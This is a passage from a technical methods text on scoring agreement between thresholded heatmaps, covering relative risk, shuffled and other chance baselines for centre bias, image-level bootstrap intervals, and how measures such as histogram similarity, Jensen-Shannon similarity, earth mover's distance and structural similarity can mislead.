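But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one image with no overlap ruins the average. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells before computing RR. This suits a table of a few hundred patients better than a table of pixels. For a 224×224 image with no overlap at 5%, the corrected RR is 0.004, which lowers the average in the five-image example from 25 to 4.3. For the same maps on VGG-16's 14×14 grid, where the top 5% is about 10 cells, the corrected RR is 0.81. The correction thus makes the weight of a miss depend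 on the image's resolution, which has no bearing on how well the maps agree. Averaging logarithms is therefore reasonable when every image has a moderate overlap, and risky otherwise.

The researcher can also pool the counts by adding the 2×2 tables of all images together and computing one RR from the total. If the images have equal kept shares and equal sizes, this gives exactly the RR of the mean overlap, 13.2 in the example. Zeros and complete overlaps in single images cause no problems. The pooled RR measures how many times as likely a salient pixel is to be comparison-relevant as a non-salient one over the whole collection.

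The mean RR doesn't have that meaning. For all the Ecoset images at 5%, the mean is 13.0, but the limits on the mean overlap show only that the pooled value is between about 4.4 and 13.0. Saying that "salient pixels are 13 times as likely to be relevant" would report the highest value in that range as the result.

Pooling pixel counts across images is safe only if each map keeps the same fraction of pixels in every image. Suppose two images have 10,000 pixels each. In the first, both maps keep 5,000 pixels and 2,500 of these overlap. In the second, both keep 100 and 1 overlaps. The maps are unrelated in both images, so each image has an RR of 1. The pooled table has 2,501 overlapping pixels out of 5,100 salient ones, and 2,599 relevant pixels out of 14,900 non-salient ones, which gives an RR of 2.8. This apparent association arises only because both maps keep more pixels in the first image.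 Percentile thresholds prevent this problem, but it can occur with thresholds set at a fixed value.

For most heatmap comparisons, the mean overlap and its distribution are enough. A researcher who also wants a relative risk can compute it from the pooled counts.

### When relative risk is worth reporting

An advantage of RR is its intuitive interpretation, which *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data* attributes to its simple definition. People who don't know kappa can understand that pixels in one set are nine times as likely as other pixels to be in a second set. An overlap of 0.5 doesn't by itself show how unusual that match is when each set covers a tenth of the image.

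Relative risk (RR) also equals 1 under independence, whatever share each map keeps. The chance level of precision, by contrast, is the target's kept share, so it changes with that share. A reader can therefore tell from RR whether two maps overlap more or less than they would under independence, even when they keep different shares or the shares vary between images.

The fixed value doesn't make the rest of the RR scale comparable between cuts, since the same overlap of one half gives values of 19, 9 and 5.67. The risk difference is a useful complement because it changes little across the three cuts, from 0.47 to 0.44 to 0.41, while RR falls by more than two thirds. Reporting the cut, the overlap and the pooled RR together makes the result hard to misread, as in "the maps share half of their top 10% of pixels, which makes a salient pixel nine times as likely to be relevant as a non-salient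 one".

Truong and colleagues give RR = 1 as the chance value for their table. This is correct for maps that are independent pixel by pixel, but two maps that both tend to highlight the middle of the frame can have an RR above 1 on any picture.

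## Finding the overlap expected by chance and the uncertainty of the result

Two maps that have nothing to do with each other still share some pixels. If the predictor keeps a share s of an image's N pixels, the target keeps a share t, and membership of one set is independent of membership of the other, the expected number of shared pixels is

s × t × N.

When two maps each keep the top 5% of pixels in a 224×224 image, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 × 50,176, or about 125 of the 2,509 pixels in each set. This is an overlap fraction of 0.05 and gives a relative risk (RR) of 1.

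### The independence baseline on seabird maps

Sansom, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing marine distribution maps for seabirds during the breeding season*, applied this baseline to seabird maps of the waters around the UK. For each of four species, they had maps built from counts along boat and aircraft routes and a map built from the movements of tagged birds. They put each pair of maps on a common 1 km grid, kept the cells above a chosen percentile of each map, and computed the fraction of kept cells that the two maps shared. To find the fraction expected by chance, they divided the expected number of shared cells by the number each map kept, which gives the fraction of all cells that each map kept.

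| Cut | Overlap expected by chance | Mean observed overlap | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.13 | 13 |

The strictest cut has the lowest overlap, but that overlap is the highest multiple of what chance would produce. The mean does not show that some pairs of maps did no better than chance at that cut. Sansom and colleagues advise against defining high use by cuts above the 95th percentile, because an important area could then go unconfirmed even when both maps are sound.

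Their baseline assumes that an unrelated map could put its busiest cells anywhere in the sea. But breeding seabirds have to return to their nests, so any reasonable map has high values near the colonies. In almost all the comparisons, the maps agreed most near a colony and less farther away. Two maps drawn by people who knew only where the colonies were would therefore overlap by much more than 5%. That doesn't matter to a conservationist who wants to know which areas to protect. Finding out whether the surveys agree on anything beyond the colonies requires a different baseline, such as a map of the distance to the nearest colony.

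### Why the baseline is too low for images

The middle of a photograph can raise the overlap between unrelated maps in much the same way as a colony. Suppose two unrelated maps each place their top 5% of pixels at random within the central quarter of the frame. A pixel from one set then has a probability of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 of being in the other, which is four times the 0.05 expected under independence, and RR is 19 × 0.2/0.8 = 4.75. If the maps use the central half of the frame instead, the expected overlap is 0.1 and RR is 2.1.

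Truong and colleagues treat an RR of 1 as the overlap expected by chance. Neither the main text of their article nor the preprint, including its appendix, reports a comparison between maps of different images. We therefore don't know how much of the overlap comes from the maps' shared tendency to highlight the middle of the frame.

The toy case doesn't explain the study's results. With the central quarter, its RR rises from 4.75 to 6.0 to 8.5 as the cut loosens from 5% to 10% to 15%, while the study's mean RR falls. Real centre bias also fades gradually towards the edges instead of stopping at a boundary. The toy case does show that the effect could be large enough to matter. With the Ecoset network, the mean overlap for furniture at 5% is between 0.14 and 0.24, a range that includes the toy value of 0.2. For animals it is at least 0.37. Estimating how much overlap to expect by chance in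 either category would require a baseline computed from the real maps.

Smoothness raises the chance level of a mean RR even without centre bias. The top pixels of a smooth map form patches, and two patches usually either don't overlap or share many pixels. Suppose each map's top 5% is a single square placed at random, wrapping round at the image edges. The mean overlap is still 0.05, but RR is 0 in the roughly 80% of images where the squares don't overlap and averages about 12 in the other 20%. The mean RR is therefore about 2.4 for unrelated maps, excluding the roughly 1 in 50,000 chance that the squares coincide exactly and RR is infinite. An RR computed from the pooled counts would still be about 1 over many images.

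### How gaze researchers deal with centre bias

Researchers who predict gaze ran into this problem when they scored their models with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For gaze, AUC is the probability that a pixel where someone looked has a higher predicted score than a pixel drawn from a comparison set. If the comparison pixels come from anywhere in the frame, a model can score higher just by predicting that people look at the middle. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) reports that a plain Gaussian blob in the centre often beats some saliency models on this score. It attributes the centre bias in gaze data to two causes: the most salient part of a picture is often near its centre, and viewers naturally look there because they can take in the most information from that point.

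Using another similarity measure may not help. *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) lists six common scores that favour central maps, including the ordinary correlation between two maps.

The usual remedy is the shuffled AUC, which takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other images. Most of these are also near the centre, so a central blob scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The shuffled AUC also corrects for other fixed viewing habits. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) uses it to compare the maps of game-playing networks with human gaze, taking the comparison points from other frames so that a map doesn't score higher just for highlighting a corner of the screen where players often look.

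The choice of comparison pixels therefore sets the chance level. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) describes this choice as the main difference between versions of AUC. A model's best map can also depend on it. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) used one set of maps with the centre bias built in for ordinary AUC and another without it for shuffled AUC. Its model scored 71.69% on shuffled AUC, compared with 67.90% for the best earlier model and 50% for centre bias alone. The two models were thus 21.7 and 17.9 points above chance, which makes the lead of 3.8 points larger than the raw scores suggest.

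Shuffling removes credit for central predictions even when they are right. As *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains, shuffled AUC penalises centre bias, scoring a model that includes it lower than one that makes off-centre predictions. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* even has an example in which a model outscores the map of where people actually looked. A shuffled baseline for two heatmaps has a similar limitation. If every photograph in a collection has its object in the middle and both maps correctly mark it, maps from different photographs will overlap nearly as much as maps from the same one. Reporting the observed and shuffled overlaps side by side is therefore better than reporting only the difference.

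### Making a shuffled baseline

A shuffled baseline compares the predictor's map for one image with the target's map for another, and changes nothing else:

1. Binarise all the maps exactly as in the main analysis.
2. Compute the overlap for each image's own pair of maps and take the mean.
3. Pair each predictor map with the target maps of all the other images, compute the overlaps, and take the mean of these.
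4. Compare the two means.

With 120 images there are 120 × 119 = 14,280 mismatched pairs, which a computer can work through quickly. There is also a shortcut when every map keeps the same share p. Let a(u) be the fraction of images in which the predictor keeps pixel u, and b(u) the same fraction for the target. The mean overlap over all pairs is then

Σ a(u) × b(u)/(pN).

This total includes the matched pairs, but with 120 images they are fewer than 1% of it and are easy to subtract.

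If the predictor keeps every pixel equally often, a(u) equals p everywhere and the mean is p, whichever pixels the target keeps. Centre bias in only one of the maps therefore doesn't affect the expected overlap. It is above p if both maps are biased towards the same area and below p if they are biased towards different areas, for example the upper half for gaze and the lower half for the heatmap. In the second case, an overlap of 0.05 at a 5% cut could indicate real agreement.

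Suppose the observed overlap is 0.40 and the shuffled overlap is 0.20. The excess as a fraction of the available range is

(0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25.

Using the independence level of 0.05 instead of 0.20 would give 0.37. If the published measure is a mean RR, the researcher should average the RRs of the mismatched pairs in the same way, rather than convert their mean overlap to an RR.

The baseline also depends on which images are shuffled together. Truong and colleagues observe that people can tell trucks, cars and trains apart by the lower part of the vehicle, and their heatmaps often highlight it. Shuffling within the transport category keeps this pattern in the baseline, so any excess overlap has to come from the particular vehicle. Shuffling across all 720 images mostly removes the pattern from the baseline, so the excess also includes overlap from features that vehicles share.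 Within-category shuffling is therefore the stricter test, and it suits checking whether two maps match on a particular picture. Truong and colleagues' images are all square, so their maps are easy to overlay, but photographs of different shapes first need a common grid of relative positions.

Researchers can also use the same maps to test significance. They randomly reassign the target maps to images, one to each, and compute the mean overlap, doing this 999 times in total. If b of these means are at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000. Each map stays whole, so every repetition preserves its smoothness and its tendency to highlight the centre.

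### Other baselines

Comparing the target's set with a round Gaussian blob at the centre of the image shows how well a predictor could do without seeing the image. The blob's width makes no difference under a percentile cut, because its top 5% is always a central disc, with a radius of 28 pixels on a 224×224 image. A more demanding baseline keeps the pixels that the target most often includes in other images. Apart from small sampling differences, this fixed set overlaps the target at least as well as the average mismatched map does, because it always uses the best positions. A predictor can therefore beat the shuffled baseline and still do worse than a well-chosen fixed set.

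The easiest way to make a random map with matched smoothness is to shift a real map by a random distance in each direction and wrap it round at the edges. This keeps the size and texture of the patches but removes the preference for the centre. The overlap between shifted maps should average about p, and its spread shows how much overlap varies by chance. Comparing shifted with shuffled maps separates the effect of smoothness on a mean RR from the effect of position. Wrapping can cut a patch in two at the edge, so the match is slightly imperfect.

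An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply, without information about classes or human judgements. An untrained network has the right architecture but random weights. Oliveira and colleagues used both in their 2024 study of brain scans with artificial lesions.

Each scan in that study had either regularly or irregularly shaped lesions, and VGG-16 networks learned to classify the scans by lesion type. Oliveira and colleagues started from networks trained either on ImageNet photographs or on brain scans labelled by sex, and retrained them to five different depths. All but the least retrained networks classified more than 90% of scans correctly. The baselines, which they call "null models", were the Sobel and Laplace edge filters and one network with random weights, whose accuracy was 50%. They measured the precision of the explanations and the baselines on the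 same 2,371 test scans, all of which the trained networks had classified correctly.

These baselines suit the task well because a lesion is a patch of different brightness, and an edge filter might find part of its outline without any information about the two types. An explanation method that beats randomly chosen pixels may therefore only be detecting edges. Oliveira and colleagues present the baseline scores as box plots and give no values in the text, so the margin over the filters is hard to state exactly. They also use only one untrained network, so their results don't show how much the score varies between sets of random weights.

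For the alignment-importance heatmaps, a useful check would be to keep the trained network, shuffle an image's 119 human similarity judgements, recompute the weights and compare the new heatmap with predicted gaze. This is useful because many of the 512 feature maps probably respond to the main object whatever their weights. If the new heatmap overlapped with predicted gaze as much as the real one did, the human judgements would have contributed nothing to the agreement. Giving all 512 feature maps equal weight would be a quicker version of the same check.

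| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher overlap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | The sizes of the sets | Some relation, possibly only a shared position |
| Shifted maps | Set sizes and smoothness | A relation beyond the luck of large patches |
| Shuffled images | All of that, plus each map's usual positions | Agreement about the particular image |
| Central blob | A fixed position | The predictor beats a guess made without the picture |
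| Edge detector | Contrast in the picture | Agreement beyond simple contrast |
| Untrained model | The architecture | Training matters |
| Scrambled judgements | The trained network and the picture | The human data matter |

Shuffled images are the best default baseline for comparing two heatmaps. The other baselines are useful when a specific rival explanation for the overlap seems plausible, but no study needs all of them.

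### How high an overlap could be

A score also needs an upper reference, like the correlation between viewers that Christian and colleagues used as their ceiling. For thresholded gaze maps, this could be the overlap between maps from two viewers or from two halves of a group of viewers. For an explanation method with random steps, it could be the overlap between two runs. The reference needs the same threshold and measure as the main comparison. If the observed overlap is 0.30, the shuffled overlap is 0.15 and the overlap between two viewers is 0.45, the observed overlap is halfway between chance and the agreement of two viewers.

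The upper reference varies between images because viewers may all look at the only face in one photograph but spread their gaze across a landscape in another. For shuffled AUC, *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) notes that even the map made from the true fixations can't reach 1, and that the highest possible score may change from image to image. It therefore makes sense to compute the upper reference for each image and average it over the same images as the score.

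The seabird maps show that an upper reference can change how we interpret a result. At the 95th percentile, tracking maps and survey maps had a mean overlap of 0.38. Pairs of survey maps had a mean overlap of only 0.33, even though they drew partly on the same boat records. Tracking and survey maps therefore agreed about as well as maps made from the same kind of data, although 0.38 looks low on its own.

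Truong and colleagues' study includes something similar, the correlation between each image's ImageNet and Ecoset heatmaps. The median was 0.80 for animals, 0.73 for fruits, 0.64 for transportation, furniture and the "various" category, and 0.56 for vegetables. In every category except animals, around 10% of images had a correlation below 0.2. Correlations between whole maps can't serve directly as a ceiling for the overlap of the top 5%, but it would be easy to calculate that overlap from the same pairs of heatmaps.

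Given these correlations, part of the difference in overlap between categories may reflect how stable the heatmaps are rather than how closely gaze follows what people compare. Animals have the most consistent heatmaps and the highest overlap with predicted gaze, while vegetables have the least consistent heatmaps and are near the bottom for overlap. Noise in the human judgements doesn't obviously explain this pattern, because the agreement between participants that Truong and colleagues quote from Peterson and colleagues is slightly higher for vegetables (0.79) than for fruits (0.75), even though the fruit heatmaps are more consistent.

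An upper reference isn't always a strict limit. The two networks' heatmaps share an architecture and the same human judgements, so they may agree more than two fully separate estimates would. Agreement between two viewers can instead set the reference too low. A map averaged over many viewers is less noisy than one viewer's map, so a good model can match one viewer better than a second viewer does.

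### Why pixels can't serve as the sample size

The alignment-importance heatmaps start out on VGG-16's 14×14 grid, and enlarging them to 224×224 stretches each of the 196 cells over 256 pixels without adding information. The usual formulas for confidence intervals still treat each of the 50,176 pixels as a separate observation.

The standard interval for RR uses its logarithm. If a pixels are in both sets, the predictor keeps n₁ pixels, c pixels are only in the target's set, and n₀ pixels are outside the predictor's set, the limits are

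ln(RR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀).

For a cut of 5% and an overlap of 0.2, RR is 4.75. Its interval is 4.3 to 5.2 if we count pixels and 1.1 to 19.8 if we count cells. There are 256 times fewer cells than pixels, which makes the interval 16 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The wider interval isn't trustworthy either. It relies on about two shared cells, which is too few for the formula. Neighbouring cells also aren't independent, because they respond to large, overlapping areas of the image.

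Sansom and colleagues took similar precautions when they correlated the maps' agreement with distance from a colony. They first moved each pair of maps to the coarser of its two original grids, because smaller cells would have inflated the sample size. They interpreted only the size and direction of the correlations and ignored the p-values, because nearby patches of sea have similar values.

Computing an interval within one image has a more basic problem. Once the maps exist, the overlap in that image is known exactly. The uncertainty is about the overlap in other images of the same kind, and more pixels from the same image cannot reduce it.

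### Resampling whole images

The bootstrap gives an interval that treats the image as the unit. For a category of 120 images:

1. Compute one overlap for each image.
2. Draw 120 images at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average their overlaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the interval.

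The pixels of an image always stay together, so it doesn't matter how strongly they depend on each other or how much the maps were enlarged.

We can roughly estimate the uncertainty from Truong and colleagues' published results. If their ± values are standard deviations over images, dividing them by √120 gives the standard error of each mean. The approximate 95% intervals for the Ecoset network at 5% are as follows.

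| Category | Mean RR | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 30.8 | 25.1–36.5 |
| Various | 17.3 | 12.4–22.2 |
| Fruits | 9.9 | 6.6–13.2 |
| Transportation | 7.8 | 5.7–9.9 |
| Vegetables | 6.4 | 4.5–8.3 |
| Furniture | 6.1 | 4.3–7.9 |

Every interval is well above 1, so sampling error doesn't plausibly explain the overlap. Animals also clearly score highest on this measure. Vegetables and furniture can't be distinguished from each other, or with any confidence from transportation. Bootstrapping the individual values would be better, because a few very high RRs skew the distribution. The intervals don't account for centre bias, which would be present in every resample.

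Sometimes even the image is too small a unit to resample. Oliveira and colleagues took about 41 slices from each person's brain scan, so their 2,371 test slices come from at most about 200 people. Slices from one brain look alike, so an interval for new patients should be computed by resampling people, keeping each person's slices together. The same applies to frames from one video or several photographs of one object.

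Resampling images leaves out the noise in the human judgements. Resampling participants, recomputing the heatmaps and repeating the comparison would account for it. The network has to run only once, because removing a feature map changes its similarities in the same way whatever people answered. Only the correlations with the human data need recomputing for each resample.

Truong and colleagues tested whether high-scoring feature maps predict unseen judgements. They split the data into five parts, repeated this eight times with different splits, and ran t-tests on the resulting 40 pairs of scores. These pairs reuse the same judgements, so they aren't 40 independent observations, and the p-values (all below 0.01) are probably too small. The journal version adds a more convincing check in which no image appears in both the training and test data, and the pattern held, though more weakly.

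### Comparing two methods on the same images

When two explanation methods are compared with the same target, some images give high overlap for both methods and others give low overlap for both. A paired test removes this shared variation by using the difference between the two methods' overlaps on each image.

Suppose two methods have mean overlaps of 0.30 and 0.34 over 100 images, each with a standard deviation of 0.20, and their overlaps correlate at 0.9 across images. If we treat them as separate samples, the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.028 and could easily be due to chance. But the per-image differences have a standard deviation of 0.09, so the paired standard error is 0.009, and the same difference is strong evidence that the methods differ.

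A simple sign-flip test gives a p-value. If the methods are equally good, each image's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher randomly flips the signs many times. The p-value is how often the resulting mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. Bootstrapping the differences gives the confidence interval. Both should use the overlap fraction instead of RR, since one image with a nearly perfect match could otherwise determine the result.

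Testing every category at every cut raises the number of false positives. Truong and colleagues' table has 36 category means, from six categories, three cuts and two networks. These means aren't independent, because the top 5% of a map is part of its top 10% and both networks use the same photographs. Choosing one cut for the main test beforehand and showing the others as a check avoids most of the problem.

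## Judging what an overlap score says about agreement between two maps

An overlap score measures how much the highest-scoring parts of two maps coincide when each map is thresholded to a stated area. If we keep the top 5% of pixels in each map and the overlap fraction is 0.4, then 40% of the pixels kept in one map are also kept in the other. If this overlap is well above the shuffled baseline, the maps agree about where the most important parts of that image are.

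An overlap score measures how far two maps agree on the top features, which is close to what people who use explanations want to know. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 opposite signs and 18 a different order among the top features. All but one said that importance values from different methods aren't directly comparable, which is a good argument for comparing sets of top features instead.

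Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k, which is the overlap fraction. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. These stricter measures account for order and sign, which the overlap fraction ignores. The overlap fraction also ignores distance and every feature ranked below the top k.

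### Near misses

Suppose two maps of a 10×10 image each keep a 2×2 square of pixels, and the squares don't overlap. Precision, recall, IoU and relative risk are all 0 whether the squares are side by side or in opposite corners, although most people would call the side-by-side case a near miss.

Pearson correlation doesn't separate the two cases either. With every kept pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0, it is −0.04 for both. Like the measures from the 2×2 table, it compares the maps pixel by pixel, so scrambling the pixels of both maps in the same way wouldn't change it. A near miss raises the correlation only when the maps are smooth enough for their blurred edges to overlap.

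The earth mover's distance does account for distance. It treats each map as a pile of earth with a total mass of 1 and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is mass times distance. For the squares side by side, the earth mover's distance is 2 pixels. For those in opposite corners, it is 11.3 pixels, because all the mass has to move eight pixels across and eight down.

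Faint scores in remote parts of the image can change this distance a lot. Moving 5% of the mass by 200 pixels adds as much to the distance as moving the whole map by 10. The distance is also slow to compute because two 224×224 maps have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels between them, so researchers usually shrink the maps first. Two maps that both concentrate their scores near the centre will be close by this measure on any picture, so it needs a shuffled baseline too.

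Speckled maps have a similar problem at a smaller scale. If two gradient maps each highlight a random tenth of the pixels in the same region, they share only about a tenth of their top pixels. Krishna and colleagues consider top-k measures meaningless for single pixels and apply them only to superpixels, segments of the image. This objection is weaker for smooth heatmaps, whose top pixels form patches. For speckled maps, blurring both by the same amount before thresholding, or averaging the scores within segments, makes the overlap easier to interpret.

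### Order and strength inside the set

Suppose thresholding keeps the same five pixels in two maps of a 100-pixel image. Those pixels score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 in one map and 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the other, and all other pixels score 0 in both. The overlap is perfect even though the maps rank the five pixels in opposite orders.

Pearson correlation over the whole image is still 0.92, because the contrast between the five pixels and the empty background outweighs the differences among the five. The correlation within the shared set is −1, which shows the reversal. But the shared set may contain only a few pixels, and it leaves out every pixel that only one map selects.

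Rank agreement is 0.2 here because only the middle pixel keeps its position. The measure is very strict. If one list runs a, b, c, d, e and the other runs e, a, b, c, d, rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both, even though four of the five are in the same order. Among 2,509 top pixels, an exact match of positions would be mostly luck.

### Scores below the cut

Two heatmaps for an image of a dog might both score the face highest, while one ranks the tail next and the other a ball on the grass. If a strict threshold keeps only the face, the overlap score will indicate perfect agreement.

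Spearman's rank correlation uses all the pixels but weights them equally. If two maps share the same top 5% of pixels but their orders are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is only about 0.14, because it mostly reflects the order of the 95% of pixels that are less important in both maps.

Histogram similarity and Jensen-Shannon similarity give more weight to high scores. Both start by dividing each map by its total, which gives two distributions P and Q that add up to 1. Histogram similarity then adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel:

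SIM = Σ min(P, Q).

Jensen-Shannon similarity compares each map with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSS = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

Both measures range from 0, when the maps share no scored pixels, to 1, when the maps are identical. If the dog's face holds 40% of the total score in both maps, with the same value at each pixel, and the remaining 60% falls on different pixels in each map, both measures are 0.4.

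Histogram similarity and Jensen-Shannon similarity give misleadingly high scores to nearly flat maps. Suppose the pixels of an image come in four equal groups. One map weights the groups 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other weights them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The correlation between the maps is zero, but their histogram similarity is 0.90 and their Jensen-Shannon similarity is 0.985. Adding a positive constant to both maps before normalising them would raise both similarities further but leave the Pearson correlation and the overlap unchanged.

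| Pair of maps | Overlap fraction | Pearson | Histogram similarity | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares side by side | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Squares in opposite corners | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Same five pixels, reversed order | 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Same four top pixels, different second regions | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nearly flat and uncorrelated, top half kept | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.985 |

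(For the fourth row, each map has four shared pixels with a score of 10 and twelve unshared ones with a score of 5.)

Histogram similarity, Jensen-Shannon similarity and Pearson correlation add information only if they use the original scores. Suppose two maps have the same number of kept pixels, all with the same value, and zeros everywhere else. Then the first two measures both equal the overlap fraction, and Pearson correlation equals the phi coefficient.

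### Opposite signs

If one map scores a bison's head +5 and a fence −4, and another scores the head −5 and the fence +4, they contradict each other completely. But ranking by absolute value puts the head and the fence at the top of both maps, so the overlap is perfect. Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement can miss this kind of disagreement because they choose the top features by magnitude.

Sign agreement would be 0 in this example. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, on photographs divided into the same superpixels. Feature agreement was 0.954 and sign agreement was 0.922, so about 3% of the top superpixels appeared in both lists with opposite signs. Sign agreement is useful only when both maps have signs and zero means the same thing in both. It can't be applied to a gaze map, which has no negative values.

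### Different measures on the same brain scans

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on eight versions of 1,980 brain scans, half from people with Alzheimer's disease and half from healthy controls. The researchers removed everything outside the brain in four versions, a step called skull-stripping, and left it in the other four. Each set of four included the ordinary grey-level scans and three black-and-white versions, made by thresholding the brightness at a low, medium or high level.

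They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through its layers to the voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The heatmaps from the grey-level, skull-stripped scans were the reference. The table shows how closely the heatmaps from the other seven versions matched the reference.

| Input to the other network | Pearson | Structural similarity | Earth mover's distance (lower is closer) | IoU, top 40% | IoU, top 10% |
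|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head, grey levels | 0.13 | 0.25 | 8.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Whole head, low cut | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Whole head, medium cut | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Whole head, high cut | 0.23 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Brain only, low cut | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Brain only, medium cut | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Brain only, high cut | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

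The whole-head version with the low cut ranks second on structural similarity and earth mover's distance, but last on Pearson correlation and both IoUs. Someone who saw only the structural similarity of 0.87 would conclude that the heatmaps were very similar, even though their most relevant voxels hardly overlapped.

Structural similarity is a measure of image quality. *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* also applies it to attention maps, and describes it as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure. The score is the average of this comparison over small windows. A window where both maps are blank counts as a perfect match, so if 85% of the windows are blank in both maps, the score is at least about 0.85 even when the other windows have nothing in common. Sparse heatmaps would probably explain the score of 0.87.

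The low earth mover's distance is harder to explain, because Tinauer and colleagues don't say in their methods section how they computed it. Their scans have almost 10 million voxels, so working out how to move relevance through the whole volume takes a great deal of computation. If they compared histograms of the scores instead, the distance doesn't depend on where the scores are located.

The measures also differ on the closest match. Pearson correlation, structural similarity, earth mover's distance and root mean square error all rank the brain-only version with the low cut closest, while both IoUs rank the medium cut closest. The differences in Pearson correlation (0.58 and 0.56) and in IoU at the stricter threshold (0.15 and 0.17) are too small to matter much. The difference in IoU at 40% is larger but may partly reflect the sizes of the sets. "Top 40%" apparently refers to the voxels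 that together hold 40% of the total relevance, so a more concentrated map has a smaller set. If 10,000 voxels hold 40% of the relevance in one map and 5,000 do in the other, IoU can't exceed 0.5.

### Different measures on the same gaze maps

The conflict is even clearer in Stefani and colleagues' comparison of networks with human gaze. They used ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, a vision transformer (ViT), and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence while updating an internal state. The table gives their average results for 107 chest X-rays. "Frozen" means that they left most of the transformer's pretrained weights unchanged.

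| Network and explanation method | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GradCAM | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| ViT, relevance propagation | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Frozen ViT, relevance propagation | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.82 | −0.01 |

Vision Mamba has the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity, but its correlation is about zero. The nearly flat maps in the earlier example have the same combination of scores without being right about any location, so these scores don't establish Stefani and colleagues' interpretation that Vision Mamba's maps are right about where to look but uninformative about how strongly. A map that concentrated on the region where the radiologist looked would have a clearly positive correlation. Comparing the gaze maps with a completely flat map would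 help decide between these explanations. If that similarity were near 0.82, Vision Mamba's score would be little evidence that its maps find the right regions.

The same problem affects the conclusion that freezing the transformer improves its explanations on X-rays. Freezing raised Jensen-Shannon similarity from 0.48 to 0.65, but lowered the correlation from 0.16 to −0.04 and accuracy from 81% to 74%. I wouldn't call that an improvement without seeing whether the top regions of the maps moved closer to the gaze.

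On the bird photographs, the two measures rank all six combinations in almost the same order, and Vision Mamba is last on both. Good agreement between measures on one kind of image therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement on another.

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked four general-purpose AI models to predict where people would look in 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places. Each model returned 20 to 25 weighted points, which a program turned into a smooth map. The human maps averaged the gaze of ten students.

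| Model | Pearson | NSS | AUC | KL divergence (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 2.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 2.02 |
| Claude | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 2.35 |

NSS, the normalised scanpath saliency, is the average score of the pixels people looked at, in standard deviations above the mean of the model's map. Gemini Pro is best on the first three measures and worst on the fourth, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a human map H and a model map A, that divergence is

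Σ H ln(H/A).

The divergence heavily penalises a model for giving little or no score to an area where people looked. If an area holds 10% of the gaze and the model gives it 1% of its total score, spread within the area in the same way as the gaze, the area adds 0.23 to the divergence. If the model gives it 0.01%, the area adds 0.69. If the model gives it no score, the penalty depends on the tiny constant that Wang and Vallejo added to every pixel to avoid dividing by zero.

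They conclude that Gemini Pro finds the right places but distributes its scores less like people do. That is plausible, but a few missed areas could have the same effect, and a wider blur would fill some of them in. They had already blurred the models' points twice as widely as the human gaze because the points were sparse. Repeating the comparison with a different blur would test whether the ranking by KL divergence holds.

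### Agreement and correctness

A high overlap doesn't show that either map is correct, because both may simply follow the edges in a picture or cover the main object.

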